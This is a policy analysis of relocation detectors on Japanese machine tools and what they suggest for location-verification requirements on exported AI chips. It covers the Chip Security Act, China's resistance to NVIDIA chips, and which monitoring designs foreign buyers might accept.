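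Techdirt's *Latest Twist On DRM Of Physical Products* presented the lock as a loss of control over something the owner had paid for. The person who had first drawn attention to the thread disagreed, in a comment on the forum page for *High-end CNC machines can't be moved without manufacturers' permission*. The commenter saw no evidence that the company was abusing the lock, and argued that abuse would quickly drive customers to rivals such as Makino, Okuma and Brother. The commenter also said that machines built in the United States for American buyers had no lock at the time. Both accounts are anecdotal, and neither shows how many owners had trouble.

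Sellers complained in more detail. In a CISTEC survey, makers wrote that a detector would make small lathes uncompetitive on price, presumably because its cost is a larger share of a cheaper machine's price. Only certain people could enter the password, so a company without a local service network had to send someone from Japan. CISTEC added that Japanese makers already had to do more than their Western rivals to manage machines after export. Makers therefore had a plausible reason to fear losing sales, but CISTEC's letter contains no figures and names no customer who switched to a supplier without the device.

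Ten years after the forum complaint, DMG Mori decided to extend the device to all its machines, which suggests that it didn't expect to lose many customers. This is weak evidence of what customers think, since they may have disliked the lock but bought the machine anyway for its precision or service.

Owners' behavior may be a better guide than their comments. In *移設検知装置のインセンティブに関する要望* (2021), the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association (JMTBA) and CISTEC told METI that machine tools accounted for most breaches of foreign buyers' promises about moving, reselling or re-exporting controlled goods. Some of those owners may have been hiding something, but many had probably forgotten the promise or never knew about it. JMTBA's *Manage machine tools made in Japan with precaution* (2024) reminds owners to contact the supplier if they merge with another company, go bankrupt, scrap the machine or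 have to evacuate it from a disaster. A manager dealing with any of those could easily overlook a form signed years earlier, but would be much less likely to overlook a machine that stops working.

### Have the detectors kept machines out of weapons factories?

The 2021 letter contains the most direct evidence that the detectors work. JMTBA and CISTEC asked METI not to treat an unauthorized move or sale as a breach if the detector had locked the machine, because nobody could use a locked machine to make weapons. Exporters would prove that it was locked with photographs of the machine, its screen and its serial number. The trade groups probably asked because such cases had come up, but they didn't say how many, and they had an interest in presenting the lock as reliable.

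Many controlled machines have ended up in weapons programs. StateWatch's *From DMG Mori to Kalashnikov* (2025) reports that Ukrainian military intelligence identified nearly 1,400 Western machine tools at more than 160 Russian arms plants, with more made by DMG Mori than by any other company. StateWatch estimates from dated videos, leasing contracts and procurement records that over 80 percent arrived before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

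That date matters because a relocation detector has nothing to detect if the maker installs a machine at the agreed address and the owner makes missile parts there. DMG Mori had its own factory in Russia before the war, and makers often assumed that Russian customers would use their machines for civilian work. *Arming the Enemy* (Morozova, Możański and Popovych, 2026) gives a similar count but describes the machines as arriving since the invasion, in breach of sanctions. StateWatch's evidence makes such a late arrival unlikely for most of them.

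Morozova and colleagues found that machine tools from DMG Mori's Polish plant were delivered to Russia at least 48 times after the invasion began. DMG Mori denied any involvement in illegal exports but said it couldn't rule out that third parties had bought machines and exported them. It also told StateWatch that it can't track older machines without the device.

So buyers have circumvented the export controls, but this doesn't establish that they defeated the detectors. The two investigations do not report whether the delivered machines had detectors or worked on arrival. A customs record can show that a machine crossed a border, but not whether it ran afterward, which the detector is supposed to prevent.

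The evidence from China leaves the same gap. The newspaper Nikkei analyzed more than 900 bidding and contract documents from the country's main nuclear weapons laboratory and found that the lab had bought many Western machine tools. Nikkei also identified one of the lab's technicians in footage of an advanced Japanese machine in use, according to Online Journalism Awards' *Western machine tools evade sanctions to fuel China’s nuclear program*, but that summary doesn't mention whether the machine had a relocation detector. The trades appear to have been legal for the Western companies, according to the same summary. After Nikkei's report, the Japanese government considered tightening its export controls (MNI's *Gov't considering enhanced export controls on military-related tech* (2023)).

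Makers don't rely only on the detector, which uses an acceleration sensor and can't detect a change of owner or military use. JMTBA's *Respond to end-users of machine tools made in Japan with precaution* (2024) asks dealers who visit a customer for another reason to check whether the machine is still there, whether it has a new owner and whether anyone is using it for military work. It also suggests finding out whether another company in the same building does military business.

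### Which lessons apply to AI chips?

A relocation detector reveals much less than usage telemetry. If a factory moves a machine three times in 15 years, the maker learns of three moves, while a GPU that sent 30 readings a second would produce about 2.6 million readings a day. The detector doesn't need the factory's part designs, which stay in the factory's own programs. A GPU location check could be similarly narrow.

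When a relocation detector locks a machine, the technician who comes to unlock it can see the workshop and perhaps the parts on the bench, which reveals more than a pair of coordinates would. Replacing on-chip telemetry with inspections could likewise expose more of a customer's work, depending on what inspectors are allowed to see.

Openness also helps. The plate that JMTBA describes states that the machine has a relocation detection system and may stop if moved, so even a second-hand buyer can find out before paying. A company that rents chips never sees the hardware, so it would need the same notice in its rental contract.

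According to CISTEC's letter, machine tool makers considered the detector reasonable for China and India, because it allowed sales from stock that METI had not permitted before. They objected to it in places where they could already sell from stock, because there it would only add cost. Chip companies and their customers might likewise accept a location check that opens a market but object to one that US export regulators add to sales they already allow.

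The technical comparison is much weaker. A machine tool is heavy and usually stays put for years, and someone has to bring metal to it, so its location is good evidence of who can use it. A GPU card is small enough to carry by hand, and a motion sensor in the server wouldn't track a card after someone removed it, so the detector would have to be part of the card or the chip. More importantly, even a perfect relocation detector would miss the remote use that the new American export rule is meant to control, because renting a chip abroad doesn't move it.

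A relocation lock would also cost more in a data center than in a workshop. A workshop that waits a month for an unlock code loses the use of one machine. If a cloud company moved 5,000 GPUs to a new building and waited 30 days to unlock them, it would lose $7.2 million in rental income at $2 per GPU-hour.

Relocation detection also makes owners depend on the maker, but machine tool owners already go to the maker for parts and repairs, and Komatsu offers its relocation password alongside those services. If a maker became slow or unreasonable, the owner could buy the next machine from a competitor. The threat of switching is less convincing against NVIDIA, which sells most AI accelerators.

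The makers also describe no way to stop a machine that stays where it is. The machine locks when the owner moves it, and the maker can then refuse to unlock it. A networked chip could in principle receive a shutdown order at any time, and that possibility worries foreign buyers far more than having to ask before a move.

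## Will foreign buyers accept AI chips that report on themselves?

Most foreign cloud companies will probably accept chips that report their location, because few have another supplier as good as NVIDIA. Governments that buy chips for their own use have more to keep secret and more reason to demand proof of what the chips contain. China has objected the loudest, but it also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so its refusals are a poor guide to how other countries will react.

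### A bill in Washington and a summons in Beijing

On 15 May 2025, eight members of the House of Representatives introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require chip companies to add location-verification technology to chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The sponsors thought honest buyers would benefit too. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), as introduced, predicts that better detection of smuggling could let more countries receive "streamlined and larger shipments".

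Chinese officials treated the proposal as a reason to distrust chips already on sale. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet and data-security regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged risks in the H20, a slower chip NVIDIA designed to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. It also claimed that American experts had described NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature, but it published no technical evidence.

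A bill about future chips doesn't show that the H20 contained anything hidden. NVIDIA immediately denied that it did, published a longer denial in August, and repeated the denial in December when it announced its monitoring software. The difference between host software and tracking hardware might not reassure a suspicious government very much.

China's purchasing guidance grew stricter over the following months. In August 2025, officials reportedly discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government work. In September, the regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another NVIDIA chip made for China. By November, new state-funded data centers reportedly had to use only Chinese AI chips.

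### Does China fear the chips or want to replace them?

If Beijing were worried only about backdoors, it would have most reason to keep American chips out of government and military systems. The August guidance fits that explanation better than the later restrictions, which applied to ordinary commercial buyers.

In November 2026 hundreds of thousands of H200s sat unused in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them into mainland China, according to CNews' *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге* (2026). Chinese technology companies badly wanted the chips. Beijing may have feared for the companies' data, but keeping the chips out also leaves more of the market to Chinese manufacturers.

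Even a Chinese university close to the People's Liberation Army wasn't deterred from buying H200s in October 2026, according to procurement records described in ChinaTechNews' *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026). The university may have planned to keep the chips off the internet, or decided that their performance was worth the risk.

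China's public complaints have mostly been about access to technology. In July 2026 its embassy in Washington accused the United States of "blocking and hobbling Chinese companies", according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. A foreign ministry spokesperson, asked in November about the university's purchase, objected to Washington "overstretching" the idea of national security, as Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026) reports. Neither quoted statement mentions monitoring.

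China has condemned limits on American chips while refusing the chips on offer, and a government that wants to end its dependence on a foreign supplier has reason to do both. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's co-founder, has argued that continued sales would keep Chinese customers reliant on American technology. Beijing therefore has good reason to refuse even a chip it knows doesn't report on its users.

The security concern may still be sincere. The H200s traveled through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). A cautious buyer could worry about tampering on the way, though there is no report of any.

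China's consent matters less now for the most advanced chips, because NVIDIA announced on 17 November 2026 that it would stop selling the H200 there. The buyers most likely to receive self-reporting chips are therefore in other countries.

### What the American bill would require

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to *Chip Security Act* (wtfvote.us). On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add it and two other chip bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. His was the last approval the plan needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than 50 years, so the chip measures have a good chance of becoming law. As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the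 final text.

A version from late June gives the best indication of the details, though the final text may differ. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would give the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported data-center chips. The mechanism would have to help verify that nobody had illegally diverted a chip to a forbidden destination. Commerce could choose different methods for different regions and companies, including:

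- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's data center;
- regular statements from an American operator, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
- timed messages between the chip and a trusted server.

None of these methods requires reading tensor activity or memory traffic. Commerce could also record every exported chip's location and "current end-user", and demand that information from anyone involved in making, selling or guarding the chips. The amendment doesn't define an end user. If Commerce decided that the term included a neocloud's tenants, the record would contain the neocloud's customer list.

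Huizenga's amendment applies the confidentiality rules of existing export law, which generally keep licensing and enforcement information from the public unless Commerce decides that releasing it is in the national interest. Commerce would also have to explain how its rules would work in countries with data-privacy or data-localization laws. But the amendment doesn't limit how long Commerce could keep the records, require anyone to notify tenants, or stop a chipmaker from collecting activity readings with the same software that checks location.

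The bill's supporters overstate one of its protections. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The June wording provides only that nothing in the section may be "construed to direct the Secretary" of Commerce to require a kill switch or geofencing, which would restrict where a chip can work. That wouldn't clearly forbid a kill switch, and another clause preserves Commerce's other powers under export law.

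Later rules could also require more than location. The amendment directs Commerce to look for ways to detect chips that someone has illegally "diverted or accessed", and later reviews would cover methods of preventing "unauthorized use". Location alone wouldn't be enough for that, so Commerce might eventually want tenants' names or activity readings. It would have to prioritize reducing confidentiality and security risks when designing the stronger requirements. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, calculates from the similar March text that these requirements might not arrive until about four years after the law takes effect, but a government that keeps its chips for five years would still have to consider them.

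### The argument over whether it can work

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, gave a different account of NVIDIA's view in an interview that *MIT Technology Review* published on 12 November. He recalled that NVIDIA's private reaction to technical safeguards was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

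This account rests on one lawmaker's memory of private conversations. Foster said NVIDIA put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. But eighteen days later, NVIDIA announced that it would require location checks from foreign neoclouds, which makes it hard to argue that a basic check is infeasible. The association's word "untested" is easier to defend, because a check that works for cooperative customers might fail against a government trying to fool it.

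Foster plans to go further next year with a bill that would require an advanced GPU to have a valid license before it could connect. Such a license could act as a kill switch. Foreign buyers who hear that the current bill requires no kill switch may reasonably ask how long that will last.

Both sides in the debate include companies with money at stake. Six companies that track international shipments of sensitive technology have endorsed the bill, according to Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*, and they might gain business from it. DQIndia's opinion article *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that the law would raise doubts about American AI technology and push away countries that should be buying it. The article does not represent the Indian government's position.

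The June amendment addresses the risk of losing buyers. Commerce would assess foreign chips every year and could waive the requirements if they hurt American competitiveness, but only after meeting several other conditions. Commerce would also recommend easier export rules for chips that carry the mechanisms. Japanese machine tool makers were likewise more willing to fit relocation detectors when doing so gave them access to a market.

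### What other buyers have agreed to

The Gulf states provide the clearest precedent. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to buy up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips or the equivalent. The approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not list in its announcement. Both companies therefore accepted some kind of reporting, but it may not have included activity readings.

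The Emirates have also let American companies run some of the hardware. When OpenAI announced its Stargate UAE data center in May 2025, the plan was for G42 to build it and for OpenAI and Oracle to operate it. Under the June amendment, an American operator could satisfy the rule by regularly confirming that every chip was there. The chips themselves might then not need to report anything, but a foreign company would be running the host country's data center.

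Malaysia and Singapore have taken steps against smuggling under their own laws. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit, with 30 days' notice, to export American AI chips or ship them through the country. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers that may have contained NVIDIA chips. Governments that already police these shipments may not object much to chips that report their location, but these steps don't show that either government would let NVIDIA see what the chips are doing.

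Since April 2025, India has required makers of internet-connected security cameras to submit hardware, software and source code to government-approved laboratories for testing, largely because officials feared Chinese spying. India could ask for similar tests of an American chip that reports on itself, though a GPU is far harder to test than a camera.

European law might make it harder to export telemetry. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to guard non-personal data held in the EU against unlawful access by foreign governments. Utilization records could fall under that rule, so a European cloud company might need legal advice before streaming them to an American server. A monthly location certificate would give regulators much less to worry about.

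### Private clouds and sovereign data centers

A private neocloud needs chips to stay in business, so refusing Fleet Intelligence would put it at a disadvantage against rivals that agreed.

Neoclouds may care more about losing customers than about telemetry readings. NVIDIA has also reportedly told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, quotes one reaction: "It will definitely hurt business." That complaint is about the revenue rule, so it isn't evidence for or against buyers accepting telemetry.

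A government buying chips for its own hospitals or universities is in much the same position as a private company, but a defense ministry or intelligence agency may keep even the location of its data center secret. Suppose a ministry registers 5,000 H100s at one site. At 40 percent of their peak speed, the chips could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about two months. Anyone with the register could work out the upper limit of what the ministry could train there, even without activity readings.

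Secret data centers also tend to be disconnected from the internet, so their chips couldn't exchange timed messages with an outside server. The ministry would have to admit inspectors or rely on an operator the US government trusted. NVIDIA's November requirement applies to neoclouds and probably doesn't cover a ministry that runs its own machines, but the June amendment has no exception for governments.

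### What could a reluctant buyer do instead?

Foreign buyers could choose Chinese accelerators instead. Huawei's Ascend chips are the best-known alternative, but choosing them can anger the US government. In May 2025, the US Commerce Department warned that using certain Ascend chips could violate American export rules. That same month, a Malaysian deputy minister announced plans to use up to 3,000 Ascend chips in a national AI project, but withdrew the remarks a day later.

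Huawei's supply is also limited. In June 2025 a senior Commerce official estimated that it could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, mostly for China. Production has probably grown since, but Chinese companies cut off from NVIDIA's best chips will want much of it. A foreign buyer would also have to adapt its software and trust a Chinese company whose chips are no easier to inspect than American ones. Crypto AG's customers faced a similar problem with rival suppliers.

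Another American chip wouldn't avoid the bill, because the June amendment covers advanced data-center chips whoever designs them.

The amendment exempts chips inside the United States, so a foreign company could avoid its requirements by renting chips there. But the company's work would then run on an American operator's machines and fall under American law, which makes this a poor solution for a company worried about American surveillance. Renting in a third country would leave the reporting in place and add a cloud operator who could see more than the chip reports.

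Chinese companies have fewer options because the November rule on remote access restricts large rentals in other countries. Kommersant's *Компании Китая опасаются ограничений доступа к чипам Nvidia со стороны США* (2026) cites a report that Chinese AI companies are reassessing their plans.

Foreign buyers could buy chips before the reporting requirements take effect or wait for better terms. If the bill became law in December 2026, Commerce would have until December 2027 to impose the first requirements. They would apply when somebody exported a chip or transferred it within a foreign country, so a chip already installed by then could probably stay as it was until its owner sold it. A government with enough money could stock up. A neocloud would gain less from buying early because NVIDIA's own requirement may apply to it sooner, and it would lose customers while it waited.

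### Which design would buyers accept?

The table compares a location report, detailed telemetry and a summary attestation that the buyer helps audit. Its judgments are all inferences from buyers' interests and past behavior, not positions that any buyer has stated.

| Design | Private neocloud | Government's own data center | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location only | Would probably accept | Might accept for civilian sites, but not secret ones | Would probably refuse an American rule |
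| Detailed telemetry | Might accept under pressure, though tenants could object | Would probably refuse | Would almost certainly refuse |
| Jointly audited summary | Would accept if it cost little | Might accept if its own engineers took part | Might accept if both countries followed the same rule |

Foreign buyers are most likely to accept location reports in the next few years, because the technology already exists and the Gulf deals suggest that large buyers will tolerate some reporting. Detailed telemetry would give foreign governments much more reason to refuse, and the June amendment doesn't require it. A jointly audited summary would suit those governments better because they wouldn't have to rely on NVIDIA's account of what data leaves the building. It would also suit an agreement that required American data centers to issue the same certificates, whereas the Chip Security Act applies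 only to chips abroad.

But joint auditing has disappointed governments before. In 2010 Huawei opened a center in Britain where British specialists could examine its telecom equipment, and an official board later oversaw their work. The board reported in 2018 that it could offer only limited assurance, partly because the specialists couldn't confirm that the source code they examined matched the software running in British networks. In 2020 Britain ordered its phone companies to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, after new American sanctions made it harder to know what chips future equipment would contain.

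A buyer of AI chips would need to do its own checks of both the firmware and the hardware, and have a veto over updates, which Washington would be reluctant to give. A large country might get those terms. Smaller ones would probably have to rely on a shared inspection body or on an ally's tests. As with Crypto AG's machines, the ally's results might not apply to the chips they receive.
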